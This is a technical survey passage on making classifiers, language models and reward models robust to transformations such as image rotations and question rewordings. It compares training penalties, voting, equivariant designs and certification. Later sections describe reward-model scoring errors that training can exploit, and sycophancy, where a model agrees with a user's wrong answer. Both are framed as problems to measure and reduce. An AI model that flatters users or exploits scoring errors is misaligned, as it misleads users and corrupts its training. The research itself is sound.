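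Invariance can carry over to new classes when the original training covers the right transformations. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) trained networks on one task and reused them for another, using artificial images with known required invariances. Performance on the second task depended far more on whether the networks had learned the invariances it required during the first than on the number of training images, the architecture, or how closely the old and new classes were related.

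## Training and design methods that go beyond random augmentation

Developers can go beyond random augmentation by searching during training for the transformations that cause failures, or by comparing the model's output for an image with its output for a transformed copy. They can also take a vote among the model's predictions for several transformed copies of an input, build the symmetry into the network, or turn every image to a standard pose before classifying it. None of these methods proves that the model will classify a photograph correctly at every angle in a range of everyday rotations, which is the aim of certification.

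### Search and penalty on one scale

Yang and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same test, so their results can be compared directly. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and tested each image on the grid of 775 rotations and shifts. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | House numbers, clean | House numbers, worst case |
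|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts and mirror images only | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random augmentation | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Random copies with KL penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| Worst-of-10 with KL penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| Gradient search with KL penalty | 90.0 | 78.9 | 96.1 | 92.4 |

Worst-of-10 training updates the network on whichever of ten randomly transformed copies of an image has the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly six times as much computation as ordinary training, because each update requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each.

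The KL penalty adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities for a copy $x'$ and those for the original $x$ to the training loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\sum_k p_k(x')\,\ln\frac{p_k(x')}{p_k(x)}.$$

Suppose a network gives an upright cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and gives a tilted copy 0.6 and 0.4. It classifies both images correctly, but the divergence between the two outputs is 0.31, so training still pushes them closer together.

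On CIFAR-10, adding only the search to random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by 12.9 points, and adding only the penalty raised it by 15.2. On the house numbers, the gains were 7.8 and 8.1 points. The penalty helped as much as the search and required less computation, since it needs only one random copy per image. Adding both raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 19.2 points, well below the 28.1-point sum of the separate gains, so the two gains overlap.

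The gap between clean and worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from 32 percentage points with random augmentation to 13 with both additions. The best network in the table still had a gap of 11 points.

Yang and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ by worst-case accuracy on the test images, which favours methods with a weight to choose. However, the penalised networks did better over a wide range of weights, so this choice probably explains little of the gain. The grid also misses some failures. On a finer grid of 7,500 transformations, the worst-case accuracy of a network trained with worst-of-10 dropped from 70.4% to 68.3%. A network that added a penalty on squared distances dropped less, from 75.9% to 74.6%, so the penalty seems to help between the grid points too.

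### How much search is enough

With the KL penalty, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.4% when training used one random copy and 77.3% when it used the worst of ten. Going from ten copies to twenty raised accuracy only to 77.5% and roughly tripled the training time.

The gradient search in the last row of the table takes five steps from a random starting point. It is a weak test, as Engstrom and colleagues had found. One penalised CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 88.2% under the gradient search but only 77.7% under the grid. Training with the gradient search and no penalty gave slightly worse results than worst-of-10 (69.7% against 71.2%), but adding a penalty gave the best results on CIFAR-10. This may be because the network can learn from the penalty on any copy whose output differs clearly from the original's, even if that copy is far from the worst one.

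Worst-of-10 also did well on larger images. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, it raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8%, from 32.9% with random augmentation. Random augmentation had also reduced clean accuracy, but with worst-of-10 it was 76.1%, about the same as for the ordinary network.

### What the penalty compares

For the row "random copies with KL penalty", Yang and colleagues computed the classification loss only on unrotated images. They used the rotated copies only in the penalty, which does not use labels. When they computed the classification loss on the rotated copies instead, worst-case accuracy was almost the same, at 73.2%. This agrees with the bound from Uesato and colleagues, in which the term for changed predictions does not use labels either.

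The margin argument in an earlier section is a reason to penalise the transformed copy whose logits move farthest instead of the one with the highest loss. Yang and colleagues tried both choices, using a squared-distance penalty and worst-of-10 selection. When they computed the classification loss on transformed copies, choosing the farthest copy gave 77.1% on CIFAR-10 and choosing the highest-loss copy gave 75.9%. When they computed it on the originals, there was no difference between the two choices.

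The best distance to penalise is less certain. With random copies, Yang and colleagues got 73.5% using the KL divergence and 71.6% using squared distances between logits. For CIFAR-10 rotations, Wang and colleagues got 46.6% using the KL divergence and 51.1% using squared distances, but their KL results varied by 4.5 points between runs, and they trained only on the two ends of the range.

Adding a penalty to search helped most in Wang and colleagues' contrast experiment on MNIST. Searching all six versions of each digit without a penalty gave a worst-case accuracy of 80.8% and an invariance score of 37.8. With the squared-distance penalty, these rose to 98.9% and 88.9. Part of the gain may come from more stable training, because clean accuracy also rose, from 84.0% to 99.4%. Even a simple network normally gets about 99% of MNIST digits right, so training without the penalty had probably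 gone badly. Plain augmentation's lower scores, reported earlier, reflect both the lack of a penalty and the use of only two versions of each digit, the original and its negative.

The same combination also did best on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. The error score, where lower is better, was 76.3 with plain augmentation, 75.6 with the penalty alone, 74.8 with the search alone and 64.6 with both. Wang and colleagues report some additional fine-tuning for the last figure, which may account for part of the difference. The score also averages over corruptions instead of taking the worst.

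### DAIR: comparing losses instead of outputs

Penalties on outputs assume that an image and its copy should get the same answer. If the transformation changes the correct label, the penalty pushes the model towards a mistake. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, avoid this by comparing losses. Their method, DAIR, adds the penalty

$$\lambda\Big(\sqrt{L(x,y)}-\sqrt{L(x',y')}\Big)^2,$$

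where $y$ is the correct label of the original and $y'$ that of the copy. With cross-entropy, the penalty is zero when the model gives the correct label the same probability in both cases, even if the two labels differ.

The square roots make the penalty weak when both losses are high, as they are early in training. Losses of 4.00 and 4.21 give a penalty of 0.003, while losses of 0.04 and 0.25, which are equally far apart, give 0.09. Training can therefore fit the originals first and then reduce the gap between their losses and those of the copies. Penalizing the plain difference between the losses was unstable in several of the experiments.

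One experiment used questions about photographs before and after an object was edited out. For example, removing one of two zebras changes the correct answer to "How many zebras are there?" from 2 to 1. The last column below gives the share of questions answered correctly before the edit that the model also answered correctly afterward.

| Training | Accuracy on edited pictures | Still correct after the edit |
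|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 45.9% | 57.9% |
| Originals and edited pictures | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 48.2% | 34.8% |
| The same with DAIR | 49.8% | 71.6% |

The KL penalty hardly affected accuracy but did great damage to consistency, because it rewarded the model for answering "2" both times.

For transformations that preserve the label, how much DAIR helps depends on what the augmentation covers. In *DAIR*, a shorter workshop paper, Huang, Sankar and colleagues (2021) trained networks on digits rotated by 90° or 270°, augmented the training data with angles around 45° and 225°, and tested the networks at 0° and 180°. Accuracy was 71.1% with augmentation alone and 84.1% with DAIR. When the augmentation covered the full circle, accuracy was 95.8% with augmentation alone and 96.0% with DAIR.

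The longer paper also found no benefit from any penalty once augmentation covered the test rotations, and it suggests that this may be true in general. Yang and colleagues' results are a counterexample, because a penalty added 15 points even though their augmentation covered the whole test range. The results probably differ because the DAIR experiments on digits measured accuracy under random rotations, where augmentation already does well, while Yang and colleagues measured worst-case accuracy.

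With DAIR, the model that minimises the total loss has an average penalty of at most $\ln K/\lambda$, before multiplying by $\lambda$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This is because a model with all its weights at zero gives each class the probability $1/K$, so its loss is $\ln K$ on every input and its penalty is zero, and the minimiser's total can be no higher. For ten classes and $\lambda=100$, the bound is 0.023. The zero-weight model also shows why a large $\lambda$ is risky, since it is perfectly consistent but cannot tell the classes apart. In the experiment with full-circle augmentation, validation accuracy fell from 96.2% at $\lambda=1$ to 72.8% at $\lambda=100$.

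### Voting over transformed copies

A developer can also leave the trained network unchanged and take a majority vote over its predictions on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each incoming image, as Engstrom and colleagues do. This requires no extra training, but the network must run once for every copy.

Voting helps when the failures are scattered. Suppose the network is wrong on 20% of the transformations near the incoming image and gives the same wrong answer each time. A majority vote over eleven randomly transformed copies is then wrong only 1.2% of the time. But if the network is wrong on 60% of the nearby transformations, the vote is wrong 75% of the time, so voting increases the error rate.

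Engstrom and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. The angles in the table are the largest rotations in training.

| Network | Clean accuracy, single answer | Clean accuracy, vote | Worst case, single answer | Worst case, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 80.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Random augmentation, 30° | 90.0% | 92.7% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| Random augmentation, 40° | 88.8% | 92.5% | 61.7% | 76.5% |
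| Worst-of-10, 30° | 91.3% | 93.4% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| Worst-of-10, 40° | 91.0% | 93.4% | 71.2% | 81.5% |

The ordinary network lost 12 points of clean accuracy because the vote replaced upright images with tilted ones, which the network handled badly. On MNIST, voting lowered the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. The networks trained on rotations improved in both columns on CIFAR-10. Training with rotations of up to 40° helped most, probably because the vote can tilt an image beyond the test's 30° limit.

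The 81.5% in the last row is higher than any result in Yang and colleagues' table. The networks and training schedules differ, but the comparison is reasonable because the two groups' results for random augmentation and for worst-of-10 training alone differ by only about two points. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training and voting together reached 56%. Neither group combined voting with a penalty, although a developer could.

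### Building the symmetry into the network

An equivariant network has its symmetry built into its architecture, so it does not have to learn it from examples. A group-convolutional network, for instance, applies each filter in four orientations, 90° apart. When the input turns by 90°, the same feature values appear in new positions and under different orientations, so pooling over all positions and orientations gives the same output.

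This guarantee covers only the transformations in the network's own group. Yang and colleagues tested G-ResNet44, whose group consists of quarter turns, mirror images and shifts. The test tilted images by up to 30° in either direction, and the guarantee covers none of these tilts because the group's smallest rotation is 90°. Without rotated training images, the network's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.9%, little better than the ordinary network's 9.5%. Training with random rotations raised it to 71.6%.

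That is 13 points above the ordinary network with random augmentation, which suggests that built-in quarter turns make it easier to learn the angles in between. But the two networks also differ in depth, so the symmetry may not account for the whole gain. An ordinary network with random copies and a KL penalty did slightly better than the equivariant network, at 73.5%. On the house numbers, the equivariant network with augmentation scored 84.9%, and the ordinary one with the penalty scored 90.7%.

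Other designs are equivariant to rotations by any angle, but only for ideal, continuous pictures, because interpolation between pixels can destroy information. For example, if a picture of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, is shifted by half a pixel, linear interpolation gives every pixel the average of a black and a white neighbour. The whole picture turns grey, and no network can recover the stripes from it. Cropping also destroys information, so the guarantee for Michaeli and colleagues' network holds only for cyclic shifts.

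Built-in symmetry and augmentation can work together. Wang and colleagues (2022) averaged accuracy on CIFAR-10 over rotations of up to 60° in either direction. Without augmentation, a group-convolutional network scored 38.5% and an ordinary ResNet 45.4%. With worst-case training and a squared-distance penalty, the scores were 73.8% and 71.1%, although training covered rotations in one direction only. However, in the 2020 experiments, a group-convolutional ResNet-34 ran about 100 times slower than the other networks, so Wang and colleagues used a smaller one.

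### Turning the image to a standard pose first

*Canonicalisation* undoes the transformation before the classifier runs. One component, the canonicaliser, estimates how far the picture has turned, the program turns it back, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Let $\phi(x)$ be the estimated rotation. If turning the picture by $g$ always adds exactly $g$ to the estimate, so that $\phi(gx)=g\,\phi(x)$, then

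$$\phi(gx)^{-1}gx=\phi(x)^{-1}g^{-1}gx=\phi(x)^{-1}x.$$

The classifier receives the same picture whatever $g$ was, so its answer cannot change. The estimate does not have to be correct, as long as it rotates by the same amount as the picture.

With real pixels, turning a picture back degrades it. Yang and colleagues trained one network to estimate the rotation and shift, and another, with random augmentation, to classify the corrected picture. When they applied the correction to the already transformed picture, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 43% and 45%, below the 58.3% of random augmentation alone. In a second version, they subtracted the estimate from the true rotation and shift and applied only the remainder to the original image, which gave 83% to 84%. A deployed system cannot do this, because it has neither the original image nor the true angle. But the difference of about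 40 points shows that the estimates were good and that the main damage came from transforming the picture twice, which adds more black at the edges and interpolates the pixels again.

A canonicaliser usually learns what "upright" means from training images that are supposed to be upright already. Photographs of insects and birds are not reliably upright, so the canonicaliser either memorises the exceptions or fails to learn a consistent pose. Schmidt and Stober (2025), in *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment*, let the canonicaliser correct its own training data. Every few passes through the data, it turns the images with the highest loss to the estimated standard pose.

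They prove that the spread of poses shrinks exponentially under certain assumptions. If each update corrects a share $\alpha$ of the images and leaves them with a fraction $\beta$ of the previous variance, the variance of the whole set shrinks by the factor

$$1-\alpha(1-\beta).$$

The best settings in the experiments corrected 1% of the images every five passes, or 20 times over 100 passes. Even perfect corrections ($\beta=0$) would then leave $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, of the variance. The formula assumes the corrected images are typical, so the reduction may be larger if the program picks the most tilted ones.

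On rotated bird photographs, the corrected canonicaliser matched random augmentation. On moth images that Schmidt and Stober rotated and shrank, it did better than the other canonicalisation and equivariant methods but not as well as augmentation. They report average accuracy at each angle, so accuracy at each image's worst angle could be lower.

A canonicaliser can also be unstable. Suppose it turns each picture so that the heavier end of an object points up. For a dumb-bell with two nearly equal ends, changing a few pixels can reverse the choice and turn the picture upside down. Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, avoid such jumps by letting each class choose its own rotation. If $f_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$, their model uses

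$$\max_{g}f_k(gx)$$

and picks the class with the highest result. If a small change to the picture alters the score by at most $\varepsilon$ at every angle, it also alters the maximum by at most $\varepsilon$, even when the best angle jumps. Lin and Levie report better accuracy than with augmentation, ordinary canonicalisation or equivariant networks on molecules, proteins and three-dimensional point clouds.

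The result is exactly invariant only if the maximum is taken over a full group. If the program searches only 30° in each direction, it covers different angles for an upright picture than for a copy rotated by 20°. But a full search can turn a 9 into a 6. The maximum also scores every wrong class at its most favourable angle, so it could harm a network trained without it. Lin and Levie use the same search during training.

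Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, give up the exact guarantee for more flexibility. Their network estimates rotation, scale, shear, reflection and shift separately, and keeps the continuous ones within fixed limits. Without these limits, training can lead to useless solutions, such as squeezing the picture into a line. The estimator shares its first layers with the classifier, so it adds little computation. But the estimated rotation is not guaranteed to change with the picture's rotation, so two rotated copies of the same picture may still reach the classifier in different poses.

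Yang and colleagues tested an older network of this type, the Spatial Transformer, on the house numbers. Its worst-case accuracy was 36.7% without rotated training images and 79.3% with them. An ordinary network with the same augmentation reached 82.6%.

### Proving a bound for the whole range

A grid search may overstate worst-case accuracy, whereas certification may understate it. Certification counts an image only after proving that the classifier labels it correctly over the entire range of transformations. The classifier may also do so for some images without a certificate, so the share of certified images is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

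Interval methods first work out which values each pixel can take as the picture turns, and then follow these limits through the network. A small example has two pixels, $u$ and $v$, and a network whose margin is $2u-3v+1$. If a rotation keeps $u$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $v$ between 0.3 and 0.5, the margin is at least

$$2\times0.4-3\times0.5+1=0.3,$$

so no angle in the range can cause a mistake.

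With a wider range, $u$ from 0.2 to 0.8 and $v$ from 0.1 to 0.7, the same calculation gives −0.7 and proves nothing. But the calculation combines the lowest $u$ with the highest $v$, and these may never occur at the same angle. Suppose both pixels brighten steadily as the picture turns, with $u=0.2+0.6t$ and $v=0.1+0.6t$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. The margin is then $1.1-0.6t$, which is never below 0.5. DeepG (2019) uses such relationships by bounding each pixel with linear functions of the angle and the other parameters. The method by Batten and colleagues described earlier refines this with piecewise linear bounds.

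Even so, the limits loosen with every layer and with wider ranges, so a verifier usually splits the range into small pieces and certifies each one. Splitting a 60° range into half-degree steps gives 120 pieces. Adding two shifts of up to 3 pixels either way, in half-pixel steps, gives 17,280 pieces for every image.

Smoothing gets its certificate from voting instead. Transformation-specific smoothing, or TSS (2021), replaces the classifier's answer with the one it would give most often under random transformations. Suppose a program rotates a picture by 1,000 random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0° and standard deviation 10°, and the network answers "cat" every time. If its true probability $p$ of answering "cat" were below 0.9931, the chance of getting 1,000 such answers in a row would be less than 0.1%. So with 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.9931.

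Now someone tilts the picture by an angle $\delta$ before the vote, which centres the random angles on $\delta$ instead of zero. The most harmful possibility is that all the angles with wrong answers lie on one side. With a total probability of at most 0.0069, they would begin at about 24.6°, or 2.46 standard deviations. As long as $\delta$ is below 24.6°, more than half of the random angles are still below that point, and "cat" keeps its majority. In general, the answer is safe for

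$$|\delta|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At $p=0.9$ the certified angle would be 12.8°, and at $p=0.6$ only 2.5°. With 10,000 unanimous answers instead of 1,000, it would be 32.0°.

Smoothing provides the known limit on the rate of change that the covering argument lacked, because the probabilities behind the vote can change only as fast as the bell curve moves. However, the certificate applies to the ideal vote over all random angles, not to the original network, and a deployed system can only estimate that vote from a limited number of copies. Like the earlier certificate for handwritten digits, it guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong.

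The calculation also assumes that turning a picture by 10° and then by 15° gives exactly the same pixels as turning it by 25°. The corresponding assumption holds for brightness changes as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white, but it fails for rotations because of interpolation and lost corners. For rotations, TSS therefore tests closely spaced angles, calculates how much the pixels can change between neighbouring ones, and adds random noise to the pixels so that a similar vote can tolerate the remaining difference. Like a dense grid, this takes a lot of computation, because TSS must classify many noisy copies at each angle.

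## Rewording as a transformation: language models and reward models

For a language model, rewording a question is the closest equivalent to tilting a photograph. The transformation set of a question contains every wording with the same meaning. Average and worst-case error are defined as before, but over wordings instead of rotations.

The set of rewordings is much harder to handle than a range of angles. A few parameters, such as an angle and two shifts, can't describe it, and nobody can search all of it. If ten words in a question each have two acceptable substitutes, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ wordings, even without reordering clauses. Deciding whether a wording belongs to the set also takes judgement. For example, "Which drugs treat migraine?" and "What do doctors prescribe for migraine?" look interchangeable, but a drug sold without a prescription answers only the first.

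### Which earlier arguments carry over

The bounds that connect invariance with error require no parameters, so they also apply to rewording. Every wording in the set has the same correct answer by definition, so worst-case error is at most clean error plus the share of questions whose answer changes under some wording. If a question has only one correct answer, two different answers mean that at least one is wrong, although with free-form replies someone first has to decide whether two replies agree. Multiplying average error by the number of transformations also gives an upper bound on worst-case error, but this bound is useless with tens of thousands of wordings.

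The margin bound also still holds, but it requires the largest shift that any wording causes in the model's outputs, and sampled wordings give only a lower bound on that shift. Covering grids, certification and the endpoint condition do not carry over, because the wordings of a question have no natural order, so there are no endpoints to compare and no known gaps to cover.

Random sampling supports a weaker statement. If a model correctly answers ten random rewordings of a question from one source, we can be 95% confident that it fails on at most 26% of the wordings that source would produce. The source is usually another language model given a particular instruction, and real users may word the question in ways it seldom produces.

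Failures found by sampling are also less reliable with text than with images. A rotation of 14° is certainly within a 30° range, so any failure that a search finds there is real, but a rewording may have changed the question. If 2% of rewordings do so, a test with one rewording per question is faulty for 2% of questions, while a test that takes the worst of eight has at least one faulty rewording for $1-0.98^8\approx15\%$ of them. The measured worst-case error can therefore be too high as well as too low.

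### The gap between average and worst wording

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured this gap for seven models in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings of each of 100 user requests, and people checked and corrected them. A judge model then estimated how likely each reply was to be better than a reply from GPT-4 Turbo, which gives a win rate instead of an error rate. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 32.2% on the original wordings and an average of 29.2% over all eleven wordings. Its win rate was 9.4% with the worst wording of each request and 54.9% with the best. Larger Llama models had higher average win rates, but the spread between their best and worst wordings was no smaller. Part of the spread may be noise in the replies or the judging, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores lies below their average even if wording makes no difference.

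The worst wording of a request depended on the model. The three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and all seven models almost never did. Neither the models' internal states nor the probability they assigned to a text predicted which wording would do worst. A fixed list of difficult wordings would therefore be a poor substitute for testing each model separately.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. They had each model always choose the most probable next word, which removed one source of noise. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and two automatic filters discarded those that seemed to change the meaning. The table gives accuracies on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

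| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 30.9% | 28.8% | 15.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

Rewording lowered GPT-4.1's average accuracy by only 2.6 points, but the model answered 17.8% of the questions correctly in their original wording and incorrectly under at least one other wording. For Qwen3-32B, reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from 21 points to 12.

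Faghih and colleagues call their results lower bounds on instability because real users vary their wording more than the test does. The limited variety does make the test understate instability, but faulty rewordings inflate the measured amount. Human reviewers agreed with the filters on 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs they checked. If each question had about eight rewordings, as in one of the mathematics sets, the remaining 2% could affect about 15% of questions, though a rewording that changes the question does not always lead to a wrong answer. On that mathematics set, a second judge model raised agreement with people from 92% to about 98%, and a substantial gap between the best and worst wording remained.

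Ordinary rewordings may miss many failures, so Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small language model to write rewordings that cause errors. It earned a reward only if a judge model accepted the rewording as equivalent. In a second stage of training, a small Qwen model also had to answer the reworded question wrongly. They tested eight models, each on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. The figures below are for the smaller of two rewording models on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions.

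| Model | Wrong after one rewording | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.3% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 25.3% |

If GPT-5's failures had been independent, it would have failed at least one of five rewordings for about 40% of the questions. Its failures are concentrated on some questions, much as image classifiers' failures are on some images. GPT-5 had answered 54.9% of all the questions correctly at first, so it answered the original and all five rewordings correctly for about 41% of them.

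These rates do not apply to ordinary users' rewordings, because the generator searches for rewordings that cause failures. It was also trained against the same judge that later decided which rewordings were equivalent, so it may have learned which changes of meaning this judge misses. On the other hand, it learned from the errors of a small Qwen model, so a search aimed at GPT-5 might find more failures.

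### Tests in which wording hardly mattered

Other recent tests found almost no effect, mostly because they compared averages. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording did not detectably change the accuracy of four models that answer questions about microscope images of tissue, but it changed between 8% and 23% of their answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one rewording for each of 262 prompts and found no reliable shift in the behaviour of four models. According to the paper, this does not rule out an effect of arbitrary rewording.

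An average can be informative about the worst case when there are few conditions and few errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three conditions: no added instruction, an expert persona, and a fixed answer format. Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0% in all three. Its error rates add up to 6.3%, so it must have answered at least 93.7% of the questions correctly in every condition. This minimum applies only to those three conditions, none of which changed the wording of the questions.

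Changes of format can also shift the average substantially. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with a standard prompt that includes worked examples, while two Claude models scored above 87% on all five. On one task, where about half the correct answers were "yes", GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with this prompt and 45.5% with a simpler one.

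### Reward models

A *reward model* scores a language model's replies. Developers use these scores to train the language model to give better replies. Training therefore searches for replies with high scores, and can find and exploit scoring errors that are rare on average.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models under 28 transformations. Some are mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary variation, including paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back. A third group applies to particular subjects, such as shortening variable names in code. Each test item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one, and the reward model is right if it gives the better reply the higher score.

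Many of these transformations can legitimately change a score. For example, quotation marks around a reply make it look worse. Wu and colleagues therefore require only that the ranking stay the same. The margin argument still applies, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. If the replies score 0.8 and 0.5, the ranking stays the same under any transformation that changes the two scores by less than 0.3 in total.

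All the models lost accuracy. In the original mathematics problems, the better reply always boxed its final answer and the worse one always put it under a heading. Swapping these formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case, so the format had served as a cue for the right answer. Of seven reward models of one type, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

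Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a reply $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. If $r$ is the model's score and $s$ the score in the training data, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha=10$. For comparison, they also trained a model by augmentation, which replaces the second term with $(r(x,\tilde y)-s)^2$. The table gives three numbers in each cell, for standard training, augmentation and the penalty. Accuracies are in per cent and drops in percentage points.

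| Type of prompt | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Drop on paraphrases | Drop on other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 93.0 / 90.5 | 78.3 / 80.8 / 82.6 | 5.0 / 3.1 / 1.4 | 15.9 / 12.7 / 8.3 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 / 67.5 / 66.4 | 54.1 / 54.6 / 57.7 | 6.6 / 6.8 / 6.4 | 17.1 / 13.3 / 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 79.8 / 78.9 | 75.3 / 72.6 / 73.1 | 11.8 / 2.4 / 3.9 | 9.1 / 7.4 / 5.8 |
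| Reasoning | 86.6 / 85.2 / 84.9 | 65.9 / 67.0 / 69.1 | 4.9 / 4.9 / 5.5 | 21.9 / 19.3 / 16.6 |

Although training had used only paraphrases, the penalty reduced the drop on other transformations for every type of prompt, and roughly halved it for both kinds of chat. Its effect on paraphrases was less consistent. It made almost no difference for harder chat, and for reasoning the drop was slightly larger than with standard training.

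The penalty also lowered accuracy on the original replies, so a smaller drop does not always mean a better model. On safety prompts, the penalised model was more stable than the standard one but less accurate, even after the transformations. On the other three types of prompt, it had the highest accuracy after the transformations. When each reward model was used to choose the best of 64 replies or to supply training data for a language model, a judge preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

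All these accuracies are averages. *reWordBench* does not report the share of reply pairs that a model ranks correctly under every transformation. That share matters more than the averages if training searches for scoring errors.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found similar instability in reward models that score a recorded attempt at a task against a written instruction. The models gave the same attempt different scores when the instruction was reworded. Averaging the scores over several rewordings helped only partly and required running the model several times. Training the model with a penalty for variation between rewordings substantially improved both stability and accuracy, and required no additional runs after training.

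### Embedding distance and the worst wording

Embedding distance was a weak guide to difficult wordings when Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tested it on Llama-2-13b-chat with the requests from Cao and colleagues. For each request, they measured the distance between the embeddings of the original and its worst rewording in the middle of the network, and compared it with the loss in reply quality. The rank correlation was 0.36, so distance accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks.

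They then used distance in training by searching for the largest change to a request's embedding that leaves the loss on the desired reply nearly the same, and training the model with that change in place. Limiting the change in loss is supposed to preserve the request's meaning. But the worst wordings are those that raise the loss, so the limit may exclude the cases that matter most. The changed embedding also may not correspond to any sentence.

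| Training | Llama-3-8B, worst wording | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst wording | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| Augmentation with paraphrases | 1.8% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 3.1% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| Search in the embedding | 2.0% | 15.5% | 1.6% | 14.1% |

The figures are win rates against GPT-4. The output penalty gave Llama the best result on the worst wording but lowered its average by almost 4 points. With 100 requests, a gain of one or two points means one or two more requests won. Every method left a gap of at least 8 points between the average and the worst wording.

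### Matching outputs or matching embeddings

A more direct comparison comes from *consistency training*, which teaches a model to behave the same with and without an irrelevant addition to the prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when that opinion is wrong. The original prompt $x$ is a multiple-choice question, and the altered prompt $x'$ adds that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. This adds to the question rather than rewording it, but the correct answer stays the same.

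The output-level version records the model's reply to $x$ before training and then trains the model to give that reply to $x'$. The activation-level version matches embeddings. If $h_{t,l}$ is the embedding at layer $l$ and text position $t$, and $h^0_{t,l}$ the same embedding before training, it minimises the average of

$$\|h_{t,l}(x')-h^0_{t,l}(x)\|^2$$

over all layers and over the positions in the ending that the two prompts share. Including all positions made training unstable. Unlike many alignment penalties for image models, this one has a fixed target, so the network cannot reduce it by giving every input the same embedding.

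Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching embeddings could help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on the altered prompt but replaced its embeddings with those from the original prompt. The model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing the embeddings at a single layer raised the rate to 65%. This is stronger evidence than the correlation Jang and colleagues found in image networks, because Irpan and colleagues changed the embeddings directly and observed the effect.

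They then trained five models both ways. The first three columns of numbers show how often each model avoided the suggested wrong answer, and the last three show its accuracy on the same test questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | Output level | Activation level | Accuracy: before | Output level | Activation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
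| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

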